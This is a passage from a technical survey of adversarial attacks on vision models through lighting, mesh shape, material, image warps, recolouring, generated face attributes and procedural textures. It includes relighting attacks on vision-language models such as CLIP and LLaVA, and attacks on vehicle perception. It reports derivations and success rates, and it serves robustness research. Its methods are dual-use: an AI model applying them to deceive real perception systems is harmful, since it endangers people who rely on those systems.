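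If the attacker can change the pixels freely, a gradient step of size g changes them by +g and −g. If the attacker controls only the lamp, the gradient with respect to ℓ is n_A − n_B = (−0.6, 0, 0.2), and the step moves ℓ by g times this vector. The pixels then change by

ΔA = 1 · (0.2g) = +0.2g,

ΔB = 0.6 · (−0.6g) + 0.8 · (0.2g) = −0.2g.

Both changes have the right sign, but each is only 0.2g. The two normals are similar, so light that brightens A mostly brightens B as well. An attacker who wanted both pixels brighter would gain 1.8g on each from a step of the same size, so the lamp is nine times as effective at changing the pixels in the same direction as in opposite directions.

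The lamp also changes pixels that don't matter to the attacker. A pixel C on the opposite slope, with the normal (−0.6, 0, 0.8), brightens by 0.52g in the same step, more than twice as much as A. If no pixel may change by more than 18 of the 255 brightness steps, C reaches the limit when A and B have changed by only about 7.

Shape and material behave differently. Suppose the lamp shines from straight ahead with strength 1, so that A has brightness 1 and B has 0.8. Tilting the surface at B alone by 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, can darken B to 0.74 and leave A unchanged. Now suppose the attacker controls only a grey value ρ, shared by the whole object and starting at 0.5. The gradient of A − B with respect to ρ is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the step raises ρ by 0.2g. This brightens A by 0.2g, but it also brightens B by 0.16g, which works against increasing A − B.

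### The same pixel limit for every parameter

Zeng and colleagues measured this difference in 2017 and published the work at the CVPR conference in 2019. They rendered objects in 55 categories from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models, and fine-tuned two classifiers on the renderings, the 8-layer AlexNet and the 34-layer ResNet-34. They attacked 233 images that both networks classified correctly and that ResNet-34 classified with particularly high confidence.

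The attacker could change the surface normals, the light and the material. The normals were a map with two angles for every pixel. The light was an environment map, a picture of the light arriving from every direction. The material was a set of numbers for how the surface reflects light, including its gloss. Each attack ran for up to 120 iterations, following the sign of the gradient to lower the probability of the correct class, with pixel changes clipped at 18 steps as described earlier. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

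| Target | Pixels | Surface normals | Light | Material | Normals, light and material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, object classification | 100.00% | 89.27% | 29.61% | 18.88% | 94.42% |
| ResNet-34, object classification | 99.57% | 88.41% | 14.16% | 3.43% | 94.85% |
| IEP, question answering | 96.33% | 83.67% | 48.67% | 8.33% | 90.67% |

This is the order we would expect from the two-pixel example. Attacks on normals work best because each pair of angles affects little more than its own pixel. The normal map for a 448 by 448 pixel image, the size used here, contains about 400,000 numbers, so attacking it is close to attacking pixels. The attack is also less physical than it sounds, because the normals at neighbouring points on a real surface have to fit together. Xiao and colleagues object that changing a normal map under a fixed camera may produce implausible shapes.

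Light and material affect the whole object, and attacks on them altered the pictures more than attacks on pixels or surface normals did. Zeng and colleagues measured visibility as the root-mean-square colour change per pixel, on a scale where each colour runs from 0 to 1. On ResNet-34 it was 0.0051 for pixel attacks, 0.0093 for normals, 0.0293 for light and 0.0552 for material. The material attack succeeded on 8 of the 233 images for that network. Changing normals, light and material together raised the success rate from 88.41% for normals alone to 94.85%, but nearly doubled the visible change.

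The attacks that changed the light rarely ran into the pixel limit, despite their low success rate. During the attacks on ResNet-34, an average of only 1.6 pixels per image ever needed clipping when the light changed, and none did when the material changed. Zeng's team had chosen small steps to avoid clipping, so many attacks probably ran out of steps or stalled well inside the limit. The team acknowledges that a more powerful optimiser could find more adversarial examples, so 14.16% is a lower bound on the share of images that some change of light within the limit could have turned into errors.

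The question-answering test used CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes of simple solids with questions about their number, colour, shape and material. The target, IEP, turns each question into a small program and runs it on the image's features. Changing the light was far more effective here, at 48.67%, though still well behind changing the surface normals. Questions about material were no easier to attack than others, because the limit on visible change left little room to alter the material. Some wrong answers did not fit the question, such as "no" to a question about an object's shape.

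The team also repeated the experiments in Blender, a 3D program that gives more realistic images but no gradients, so they estimated each gradient from two renderings. For object classification they could change 14 numbers, 5 for light and 3 each for the object's rotation, position and colour. Of 102 images, they fooled AlexNet on 14 and ResNet-34 on 6, whereas pixel attacks with the same number of steps succeeded on 99 and 102. On CLEVR they fooled IEP on 22 of 100 targets, compared with 66 for pixel attacks. Many of those 22 attacks worked mainly by changing the colour of the object in the question, which could have made the original answer wrong, but Zeng and colleagues inspected the results and judged that it had not.

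### Light as a sum of broad patterns

The 147 lighting numbers that Liu and colleagues gave the attacker are the weights U in a sum of fixed patterns, the spherical harmonics Y. The light u arriving from direction ω is

u(ω) ≈ Σ_l Σ_m U_lm · Y_lm(ω), with l from 0 to 6 and m from −l to l.

The index l sorts the patterns into bands. Band 0 is a single constant pattern, with equal light from every direction. The three patterns in band 1 are each strongest on one side of the sphere and weakest on the opposite side, and together they play the same role as the lamp vector ℓ in the example. Higher bands alternate more quickly between light and dark. Band l has 2l + 1 patterns, so seven bands have 1 + 3 + ... + 13 = 49 patterns. Each colour channel has its own weights, so the attacker can also tint the light from one side.

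These 147 numbers give less freedom than their count suggests. A matte surface collects light from the whole hemisphere in front of it, which averages out fine detail. In the formulas that Liu and colleagues give, each pattern affects a pixel's brightness by A_l · Y_lm(n), with the factors

A₀ = π, A₁ = 2π/3, A₂ = π/4, A₃ = 0, A₄ = −π/24, A₅ = 0, A₆ = π/64.

Bands 3 and 5 have no effect on a matte object, so 54 of the 147 weights can be changed without altering the image. Bands 4 and 6 have a small effect, so the image depends mostly on bands 0 to 2, which have nine weights per colour. Liu's team treat the smoothness as an advantage, because natural light also consists mostly of broad patterns and the attack cannot drift towards unrealistic ones.

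Liu and colleagues attacked ResNet-101, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, with rendered objects in front of background images. The network recognised one T-shirt with 86% confidence, but under an adversarial light it classified the shirt as a miniskirt with 28% confidence and gave T-shirt only 21%. It classified another scene as a water tower with 48% confidence. An attack usually needed fewer than ten iterations and took a few seconds, whereas Zeng's method took 12 minutes on average. To fool the network from several cameras with the same light, Liu and colleagues added up the gradients from all the views before each step.

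They also restricted the light to what the sky can produce. The Preetham skylight model describes a clear or hazy sky with three numbers: two angles for the position of the sun and the turbidity, or cloudiness, of the air. All the U_lm are formulas in these three numbers, so the attack needs one more factor in the chain rule. For the sun's height θ_s it is

∂C/∂θ_s = Σ ∂C/∂U_lm · ∂U_lm/∂θ_s.

Adversarial skies exist, but Liu's team report that they are harder to find because the sky has so few adjustable parameters. Moving the sun changes nearly every light coefficient at once, which makes the pixels even more dependent on one another.

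### Moving the corners of a mesh

For shape, the attacker moves the corners of the triangles. Liu's gradient passes through the normals, so it needs the effect of a corner's position v on the triangle's normal n. Liu and colleagues obtain it from the height of the triangle. Let h be the shortest vector from the corner to the opposite edge. Then

∂n/∂v = h nᵀ / ‖h‖².

Sliding the corner within the plane of the triangle leaves the normal unchanged, but lifting it out of the plane by a small distance d tilts the triangle by about d/‖h‖. At Liu's limit of 0.002, a triangle 0.02 high tilts by about 0.1 radians, enough to darken pixel B in the example from 0.8 to 0.74. Liu's team subdivided their models until each had more than 10,000 corners to give the attack more freedom. Smaller triangles also make each movement more effective, since halving a triangle's height doubles its tilt.

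Such changes made the network classify a banana, which it had recognised with 99% confidence, as a slug with 91% confidence. Changes to the shape of a jaguar made the network classify it as a cat from one viewpoint and a dog from another.

Small triangles that move independently make a surface rough. Xiao and colleagues, whose MeshAdv attack appeared at the same conference as Zeng's paper, added a penalty against this. If Δv_i is the movement of corner i, the penalty is

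Σ_i Σ_q ‖Δv_i − Δv_q‖²,

where q runs over the corners joined to i by an edge. A corner with six neighbours that moves alone by d costs 12d², because the sum counts each edge from both ends. If a whole patch moves together by d, only the edges around its border cost anything. The penalty therefore favours broad dents over spikes. Its weight is adjustable, and the team searched for a suitable value in five rounds of 1,000 steps each.

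MeshAdv used Kato's renderer to attack two classifiers, DenseNet and Inception-v3. The original objects had a single uniform colour, so the classifiers had to rely on shape. The objects came from seven classes, including aeroplane, bicycle, chair and sofa. Each class had 72 camera and light settings, chosen so that the classifiers identified all the original shapes correctly. All the attacks were targeted, and each object had to be mistaken for each of the other six classes in turn.

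At the viewpoint used for the optimisation, MeshAdv's shape changes succeeded 100.0% of the time on DenseNet and 99.8% on Inception-v3. Even for the hardest target class, the rates were 100.0% and 98.6%. These rates are higher than Zeng's, though MeshAdv penalised roughness and set no hard limit on how far a vertex could move. The largest movements were in sharply curved areas close to the camera, such as the edges of an aeroplane's tail. Xiao's team explain that moving vertices there changes the surface normals most, which alters the shading.

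Xiao and colleagues then checked whether people still recognised the objects. They showed each picture for two seconds and asked participants to choose between the true class and the class the network had been led to predict. The 49 participants gave 3,820 answers, of which 99.29% were correct. The changes had therefore preserved the correct label, as the definition of an adversarial example requires. The test is weaker evidence of whether the changes were noticeable, because someone who sees a dented aeroplane will still choose "aeroplane" over "bicycle".

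In a few demonstrations, the same method also made an object detector, YOLOv3, miss objects that had not been altered. In a synthetic room, Xiao's team reshaped a model of a rabbit on a desk until the detector no longer detected the desk. In a photograph of a street, they estimated the daylight, inserted a reshaped object and made YOLOv3 miss a real dog or bicycle.

### Other viewpoints, networks and renderers

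An attack that works in one picture may depend on details that disappear when the camera moves. Liu and colleagues sampled 500 correctly classified views of a shape, optimised the light or the shape to fool the classifier on a few of them, and tested the result on the others. Light optimised on one view fooled the classifier on 29.4% of unseen views, and light optimised on five fooled it on 64.2%. The corresponding figures for shape were 0.6% and 3.6%.

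This reverses the advantage that local changes have at a single view. A new viewpoint moves a triangle the attacker has tilted to another part of the image or hides it, which disrupts the shading pattern that fooled the network. A change of light affects the whole object, so much of its effect is still visible from a new view. The coupling that makes light hard to optimise probably also helps its effect carry over to new views.

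Xiao and colleagues had much more success with shape. They optimised on 5, 10 or 15 views and tested on 20 others from the same range of camera angles. The table gives their targeted success rates.

| Views used in the optimisation | Range of 15° | Range of 35° | Range of 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

These results do not contradict the 3.6%, because MeshAdv had to cover a range of at most 60 degrees and could use up to 15 views. Its smoothness penalty also favoured broad deformations that look similar from nearby angles. More views help, but a wider range is harder to attack across even when the views are about equally dense. Five views over 15 degrees gave 67%, while 15 views over 60 degrees gave 48%.

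Attacks on light and shape also transferred between networks. Liu and colleagues took 5,000 scenes that fooled a ResNet and tested them on four other classifiers. Adversarial light fooled AlexNet in 81.2% of cases, SqueezeNet in 78.6%, VGG in 65.0% and DenseNet in 43.5%. Adversarial shapes fooled each network slightly less often, with rates from 71.1% on SqueezeNet down to 40.1% on DenseNet. AlexNet and SqueezeNet are comparatively weak classifiers and may also misclassify some of the unaltered renderings, so the DenseNet figures are better evidence for transfer.

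Xiao and colleagues took shapes computed with Kato's renderer, rendered them in the photorealistic Mitsuba with the same camera and lighting, and tested them on the same networks. DenseNet still misclassified 59.8% of them and Inception-v3 60.9%. The rate varied widely with the attack's target class. On Inception-v3, it was 83.3% for bicycle and 32.1% for chair. However, the networks rarely predicted the target class, so most of the attack's control over the result was lost when the renderer changed.

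When the camera and lamps in Mitsuba were unknown, Xiao's team first fitted the camera to the object's outline, then fitted five lamps and a constant background light to its shading. During the attack they added small random changes to these estimates so that the shape would still work if the estimates were slightly wrong. The method made a classifier label an airliner as a hammerhead shark in Mitsuba's rendering, and made a detector miss a chair. These single demonstrations show that a targeted transfer is possible, but they don't measure how often it works.

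### Why two studies disagree about light

Zeng and colleagues found light hard to attack, with 14.16% success on ResNet-34. Liu and colleagues found adversarial light within seconds, and it carried over to new views far better than adversarial shape. The two teams allowed the attacker very different changes. Zeng's team limited the change in every pixel to 18 brightness steps, which severely restricts light because, as pixel C showed, pixels that don't help the attacker may reach the limit. Liu's team either limited the light coefficients or let them vary freely, and set no limit on the pixel changes. In the examples they show, the largest pixel change is 0.12, 0.53 or 0.82 of the full brightness range. The smallest of these is about 31 steps, well beyond Zeng's limit, and the largest is about 209.

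Liu's team argue that large changes are acceptable because the pictures still look natural, and a person can still recognize a strongly lit T-shirt. Xiao and colleagues consider the visibility of these changes a weakness of the attack. Which view is right depends on whether the attacker has to avoid notice, so the disagreement is more about the threat model than the networks.

The lighting models also differed. Liu's gave exact gradients for matte objects. Zeng's learned renderer also had to handle gloss, and errors in its gradients could have sent some attacks in the wrong direction. Zeng's small steps would have made this worse.

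The choice of target probably widened the gap too. Zeng's team attacked classifiers that they had fine-tuned on renderings, using images on which ResNet-34 was most confident. Liu's ResNet-101 was trained on photographs but had to recognise synthetic objects among ImageNet's many similar categories. Neither study isolates these factors. A fair comparison would test both kinds of light on the same images and network, once under a pixel limit and once under a parameter limit.

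### Relighting photographs for vision-language models

Since 2025, researchers have tested lighting attacks on vision-language models, which connect images with text. CLIP models score how well an image matches each of several captions, so they can classify it without task-specific training. Others, such as LLaVA and BLIP-2, describe images and answer questions about them.

In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) relit 300 photographs from the COCO dataset. Their attacker places three soft-edged lamps in the picture and sets the position, strength and radius of each, 12 numbers in total. IC-Light, a diffusion model trained to relight photographs, then generates the new image by removing noise step by step. It relies on learned patterns of lighting, so the result is not guaranteed to obey optics. The attack penalises large differences from the original photograph, and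 it searches without gradients because the team treated IC-Light as non-differentiable.

*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 300 photographs to test a simpler attack, a single triangle of coloured light. Nine numbers describe the triangle: two for its centre, one for its size, three for its colour and three for the directions of its corners. The size limit keeps the triangle below about 5% of a square image. The table shows how many photographs four CLIP models still classified correctly when choosing from 80 labels. It also includes an older attack that casts an artificial shadow.

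| Model | Unaltered | Shadow | Three random lamps | Three optimised lamps | Optimised triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 84% | 71% | 46% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 82% | 81% | 64% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 95% | 93% | 84% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 79% | 67% | 51% | 11% |

OpenCLIP lost 26 percentage points with randomly placed lamps and 51 with optimised ones, so about half of the damage came from relighting the photograph at all. Part of that may come from IC-Light, which can alter a picture in ways unrelated to the lamps. When Liu, Ruan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the images' naturalness on a four-point scale, the score fell from 3.65 for the originals to between 2.24 and 2.56 for random lamps and about 2.1 for optimised ones. The results show a weakness to unusual light, but many of the images no longer looked like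 ordinary photographs, at least by GPT-4o's ratings.

The triangle did more damage with fewer parameters, so parameter count alone does not determine how strong an attack is. A bright, sharp-edged shape placed on the most informative part of an object changes a few pixels a great deal, whereas three soft lamps change many pixels gradually. The triangle may also benefit from an unrealistic simulation. Zhao and colleagues lay a colour over the photograph at 50% transparency. If they mix the two in the usual way, a dark triangle halves the brightness of a white surface, but a real torch can only add light. Their main comparison has no randomly placed triangles, so the share of the damage due to optimisation is unknown.

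Both teams then tested their images on models that generate text. They computed each attack on the image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers, and passed the result to models built on encoders of the same kind. Liu, Ruan and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.6 answered 64% of questions correctly on the original photographs, 50% with random lamps, 43% with optimised lamps and 64% with the shadow attack. BLIP-2 with a ViT-L encoder answered 63% correctly on the originals, 48% with random lamps, 38% with optimised lamps and 50% with shadows. Zhao and colleagues report that the triangle lowered captions' scores for consistency with the image by about 28% for OpenFlamingo, 21% for BLIP-2 and 15% for LLaVA-1.6.

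There is only weak evidence for both teams' suggestion that larger models resist light better. EVA-CLIP, the largest of the four classifiers, lost least in the test with three lamps. But with the triangle, OpenCLIP, the smallest, lost 68 percentage points, less than the two mid-sized models, which lost 75 and 82. The text-generating models differ in architecture and training as well as in size. None of the models in these experiments is newer than early 2024, so the results provide little direct evidence about the systems in use in late 2026.

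*Light as Deception* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly how much freedom a light attack needs. It also uses IC-Light, but computes gradients through it. GPT-4o proposes two starting colours and a direction to suit the photograph. A simple function turns these into a lighting image that blends smoothly from one colour to the other, and IC-Light relights the photograph to match. The attack first adjusts the colours and their balance, then changes the lighting image point by point.

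CIDEr scores how closely BLIP-2's captions agree with descriptions written by people. The score was 1.330 for the original photographs. Adjusting only the few lighting parameters reduced it to 1.136, a fall of 15%. Changing only the lighting image reduced it to 0.868, a fall of 35%, and doing both reduced it to 0.811. Most of the attack's strength therefore came from the lighting image, which is not limited to those few parameters and lets neighbouring points vary separately. GPT-4o's suggestions made little difference, since starting from random colours gave 0.829.

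The comparison starts from the original photographs, so the 15% includes any damage relighting does before optimisation. Yang and colleagues note that IC-Light's standard modes alter the background content as well as the light, so they used plain lighting images to prevent this. Their evidence that the results look natural is mixed. It comes from NIQE, an automatic quality score in which lower is better. For BLIP, the attacked images scored 9.78, against 5.79 for the originals. For BLIP-2, they scored 8.35, better than the originals at 9.52, which makes NIQE a poor substitute for human ratings.

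### Newer attacks on shape

Relighting needs only a photograph, which may be why it was used against vision-language models before changes of shape were. Newer work that uses 3D models often changes the surface pattern. For example, *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) optimises a car's texture through a neural renderer. The studies of vision-language models described here do not vary gloss, so Zeng's figures remain the main evidence on material as a separate parameter.

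Some vision-language models take a 3D object directly as input, without a camera or renderer. *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes attacks on these models that adjust the limit on deformation after each round, tightening it for an object that already fools the model and relaxing it for one that does not. Easy objects therefore end up with smaller deformations than difficult ones, and the success rate does not refer to a single threat model. Comparing it with a rate under a fixed limit requires knowing how large the deformations became.

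Shape attacks also target LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes an attack on vehicles that share what their sensors detect. The attacker designs an object that the victim vehicle fails to detect while vehicles at other angles see something ordinary. In one version, the object is a normal car with changes confined to a chosen part of its surface, such as the rear. In another, it is a small part attached to a host vehicle, mostly hidden from the other vehicles and easy to mistake for luggage on the boot. LiDAR detectors use processing steps that have no gradient, so the attack replaces these with differentiable approximations.

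This attack is designed so that the adversarial shape fails from other viewpoints, which was a weakness for Liu's team. The vehicles' reports conflict only if the shape deceives one vehicle but not the others.

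## How do structured attacks work when there is no 3D scene?

An attacker who has only a photograph can still use the chain rule by passing the photograph through a differentiable function with adjustable parameters. This function replaces the renderer, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. Objects in a flat picture do not move in front of one another, so the sudden changes in visibility that complicate rendering mostly disappear. The renderer's physical constraints, such as keeping shading consistent with shape, are also lost. A transformed photograph may therefore match no possible scene, so each method needs its own limit to keep the result plausible.

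### Warping

A warp moves the contents of a picture without adding new colours. A rotation or a shift is a warp with only one or two parameters, few enough for an attacker to use plain search. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced stAdv, an attack that gives every pixel its own displacement.

For each pixel i of the new image, the flow field stores two numbers, Δu and Δv, which point to the place in the original where the pixel gets its colour. That place usually falls between pixels, so the attack blends the four nearest ones by bilinear interpolation:

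x_adv(i) = Σ_q x(q) · (1 − |u − u_q|) · (1 − |v − v_q|), with u = u_i + Δu and v = v_i + Δv.

Take the pixel at (3, 5) and a flow of (0.4, 0.25), which points to (3.4, 5.25).

| Original pixel | Brightness | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 0.9 | 0.6 · 0.75 = 0.45 |
| (4, 5) | 0.2 | 0.4 · 0.75 = 0.30 |
| (3, 6) | 0.6 | 0.6 · 0.25 = 0.15 |
| (4, 6) | 0.4 | 0.4 · 0.25 = 0.10 |

The new brightness is 0.405 + 0.06 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.595. Its slope with respect to Δu is the brightness difference between the right and left columns, weighted by row:

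0.75 · (0.2 − 0.9) + 0.25 · (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.575.

The slope of the pixel's brightness with respect to Δv is 0.6 · (0.6 − 0.9) + 0.4 · (0.4 − 0.2) = −0.10. If the attacker's loss rises by 2 per unit of brightness at this pixel, the slope of the loss with respect to Δu is 2 · (−0.575) = −1.15. The attacker therefore increases Δu, which darkens the pixel and lowers the loss.

The formula has a kink wherever the flow points exactly at a pixel, because moving left from there brings in a different neighbour from moving right. A flow of zero, which leaves the picture unaltered, has a kink at every pixel. At a kink, optimisers use a valid substitute for the slope called a subgradient, as *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) describes for the same kind of interpolation.

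In an area of uniform colour, all four neighbours are equal, so both slopes are zero and moving the pixel has no effect. This explains why Xiao's team found the largest displacements near edges. In a photograph of a mountain bike that the attack made a network label as a goldfish, a dog or a cat, nearly 90% of the flow fell on the bike.

Norm limits suit warps badly. Shifting a picture by one pixel looks like no change to a person, but every pixel along a sharp edge may change by most of the brightness range. The attack therefore penalises uneven movement. It minimises

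C(x_adv) + τ · Σ_p Σ_q √( (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² ),

where q runs over the neighbours of pixel p. The cost C reaches its minimum once the target label has the highest score, and in the main experiments τ was 0.05. Moving the whole picture together costs nothing.

MeshAdv's penalty for rough surfaces used squared differences, but the stAdv penalty does not. Suppose the flow along a row of pixels rises from 0 to 1. The stAdv penalty is 1 whether the flow rises in one jump or in ten steps of 0.1. With squared differences, the penalty would still be 1 for the jump but only 0.1 for the ten steps together. The stAdv penalty therefore discourages movement that varies back and forth, but it doesn't favour a gradual bend over a tear. This may explain why such attacks in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) tended to shuffle pixels within small regions rather than bend whole shapes, whatever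 the value of τ. A hard limit on the flow, used in *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019), is another way to restrain the warp.

Xiao and colleagues' targeted attacks succeeded on at least 99.95% of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset against each of three networks. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, they succeeded on 99.56% against a ResNet-32 and 98.84% against a much larger network. To test realism, the team warped larger photographs and showed each beside its original for two seconds. The 93 participants picked the warped picture as the more realistic in 47.01% of 2,740 answers, where 50% would mean that they could not tell the two apart. This test used only ordinary photographs, for which the team had chosen τ to keep the deformation small, so its result does not extend to digits, whose label depends entirely on the shape of a few strokes.

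Blurring the warped CIFAR-10 images with a 3 by 3 average raised the networks' accuracy to only 45% to 50%, whereas the same blur restores accuracy to about 70% or 80% on pixel attacks. Once the attacker included the blur in the gradient calculation, the attack's success rate returned to nearly 100%.

Later variants keep the interpolation formula and change where or how they apply the flow. *SSTA* (2023) warps only a salient region of the image. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) moves the colour and leaves the brightness in place, so outlines stay sharp. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) computes a single flow field to use on all images. *STBA* (2024) warps the fine detail of an image and estimates the gradient from a black-box model's outputs.

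### Recolouring

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, left every pixel in its place and changed colours by a rule. One function f maps each old colour to a new one, so two pixels that start with the same colour also end with the same colour. Their attack, ReColorAdv, stores f as a grid of points in colour space. Each grid point j has an adjustable new colour θ_j, and any colour c between grid points gets a blend of the eight around it:

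f(c) = Σ_j w_j(c) · θ_j.

The gradient for a grid point adds up the effects on every pixel whose colour lies nearby:

∂C/∂θ_j = Σ_i w_j(c_i) · ∂C/∂f(c_i).

Suppose the grid for a grey picture has points at 0.40 and 0.44. A pixel of 0.41 takes three quarters of its new value from the lower point and a quarter from the upper one. A pixel of 0.43 has the opposite weights. Raising the lower grid point by 0.04 brightens the 0.41 pixel by 0.03 and the 0.43 pixel by only 0.01, so the attacker can change similar greys by slightly different amounts but must change identical greys by the same amount.

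The map is a single function, but it still gives the attacker a lot of freedom. In ordinary red-green-blue (RGB) coordinates, its grid has 25 points along each axis and 46,875 adjustable numbers, while a CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels and 3,072 colour values. In an image where few colours repeat, the grid alone would let the attacker change many pixels almost independently. Laidlaw and Feizi prevent most of this with a smoothness penalty, similar to the one in stAdv, that makes neighbouring grid points shift by similar amounts. They also limit each colour's shift to 0.1 along each RGB axis, which is about 25 of the 255 steps and three times the usual limit for pixel attacks.

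RGB distances match human perception poorly, and RGB attacks left visible bright green patches, so the team also used CIELUV, a colour space that separates brightness from colour and spaces colours roughly as people perceive them. The CIELUV grid had 16 levels of brightness and 32 along each colour axis. With more brightness levels, the attack could turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

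Recolouring images reduced an undefended ResNet-32's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 5.9% in RGB and 3.0% in CIELUV. In the same experiments, stAdv reduced it to 0.9%, and a pixel attack with a limit of 8/255 reduced it to zero. A network that first converted every image to grey was also vulnerable. The CIELUV attack reduced its accuracy from 88.3% to 4.1% by changing how light or dark the greys were.

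Laidlaw and Feizi also proved that recolouring followed by small pixel changes can produce images that neither can produce alone. For example, two pixels both have brightness 0.5. The recolouring can multiply both by the same factor between 0.9 and 1.1, and the pixel attack can change each by up to 0.03. Multiplying both by 0.9 and then adding 0.03 to the first gives 0.48 and 0.45. The pixel attack alone cannot produce this pair because the second pixel has changed by 0.05, and recolouring alone cannot because it keeps the two equal. In their experiments, combining attacks made them stronger with little increase in visible change, and sometimes a decrease, as measured by LPIPS, a distance between images that correlates with human judgement.

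### Attributes of a face

A learned generator can add things that the photograph lacks, which warps and colour maps cannot do. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee et al., 2019) used generators that edit portraits through named controls such as age or eyeglasses. One type, the Fader Network, has an encoder that compresses a photograph x into a code and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from it. Training penalises any trace of the chosen attribute in the code, so the decoder has to take that attribute from a separate number a. The edited picture is G(x, a), and the attacker computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to a by backpropagating through the classifier and then the generator.

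The target network labelled faces as male or female with 99.7% accuracy on ordinary photographs. The team edited 500 test images, either by following the gradient or by trying ten random settings of the controls and keeping the one on which the classifier did worst. The last two rows use AttGAN, a generator with 13 controls, five or six of which the attacker could adjust.

| Controls | Accuracy after the gradient attack | Accuracy after ten random settings |
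|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 52% | 89% |
| Age | 35% | 96% |
| Nose shape | 14% | 90% |
| Eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3% | 89% |
| Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1% | 81% |
| Eyeglasses, age, smile | 3% | 87% |
| Eyeglasses, age, nose shape, in three successive generators | 18% | 55.6% |
| Age, nose shape, eye shape, in three successive generators | 20% | 93% |
| Eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour (AttGAN) | 70.4% | 32.8% |
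| The same five and eyebrows (AttGAN) | 39.4% | 40.4% |

Some of these figures reflect how the search was run more than how robust the classifier is. Ten random values can cover a single control well, yet accuracy was 90% under random nose shapes and 14% under the gradient attack. If both searches covered the same range, the harmful settings would have to occupy only about 1% of it for a typical face. The optimiser more likely left the range used for the random settings, since the published algorithm has no step that returns the setting to an allowed set. A nose-shape control pushed beyond its training range may alter much more than the nose.

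Joshi and colleagues conclude that extra attributes make the attack stronger, and the Fader results with several controls in one network support this. The AttGAN results are weaker evidence. An attacker with six controls can leave the sixth, eyebrows, unchanged, so the strongest possible attack with six is at least as strong as with five. Yet random search brought accuracy down to 32.8% with five controls, while neither search method got below 39.4% with six. The fall from 70.4% with five controls to 39.4% with six may therefore come from a poor search in the five-control case. The team also proved a bound on the error rate of a linear classifier under attacks that add combinations of k fixed patterns. The bound depends on k, not on the number of pixels. Face generators are not linear, so the bound is at best an analogy for them.

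The comparison with pixel attacks is also hard to interpret. Joshi's team set the L-infinity limit for these attacks at 1.74 to match the largest change their own edits made to any pixel. If colour values ran from −1 to 1, as is common for such generators, this limit would allow a pixel attack to turn black almost to white. PGD still left 26.2% accuracy, which suggests that its settings were weak, while a stronger pixel attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

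Many edited faces with obvious distortions did not fool the classifier, so looking unnatural was not enough to cause errors. An edit that changed the classifier's answer was also not necessarily a valid adversarial example. Adding a moustache, for instance, may change how a person would label the face, and the classifier's new answer could then match the person's.

Some later attacks replace the generator with a diffusion model, including the 2025 relighting attacks that use IC-Light, in which the attacker adjusts lamps or lighting images. If the attacker computes gradients through the diffusion model, each denoising step adds a factor to the chain rule, so more steps require more computation and memory.

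### Procedural textures

An earlier collection of attacks by Kang and colleagues included fog, snow and compression artefacts, but someone had to program each one, which is slow. *RenderAttack* (Hazra, Bie and colleagues, 2024) instead uses procedural texture graphs that digital artists had already designed. Such a graph builds an image in steps. Some nodes generate patterns such as noise or stripes, others blur, distort or blend them, and sliders control each step. Hazra's team took graphs that alter an image and converted them into differentiable transformations, so an attacker can set the sliders using gradients.

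A small graph of this kind might cover a photograph with stains. Let n be a fixed noise pattern, t a threshold that decides how much of the noise becomes a stain, and a the opacity. With the sigmoid s from the blurred-edge example, the new pixel is

y = (1 − a) · x + a · s(10 · (n − t)).

For x = 0.6, n = 0.5, t = 0.4 and a = 0.2, the sigmoid is 0.731 and y is 0.626. The slope of y with respect to the opacity a is 0.731 − 0.6 = 0.131, and with respect to the threshold t it is −0.2 · 10 · 0.731 · (1 − 0.731) ≈ −0.39. A hard threshold would give a crisper stain, but the slope with respect to t would be zero almost everywhere, as it is for an edge sampled only at pixel centres.

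Hazra and colleagues curated 160 new attacks and introduced ImageNet-RA, a benchmark for testing ImageNet classifiers. They found that it challenged existing robust models and covered kinds of change that earlier attacks had missed. This variety is the approach's main advantage, because developers can prepare for a handful of standard attacks. However, graphs that share the same noise patterns and blending steps may produce similar attacks, so the 160 graphs may not amount to 160 independent tests. Some textures could also cover the part of the object that a person needs to see to recognize it.

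### Several transformations in sequence

A real photograph may be rotated, dark and tinted at once, and an attacker can likewise apply several transformations one after another. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, write a sequence of n attacks as

x_adv = A_π(n)( … A_π(2)( A_π(1)(x) ) … ),

where π is the order. Their set consists of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation and an L-infinity pixel attack. The first five have one parameter each, and PGD adjusts that parameter within an interval.

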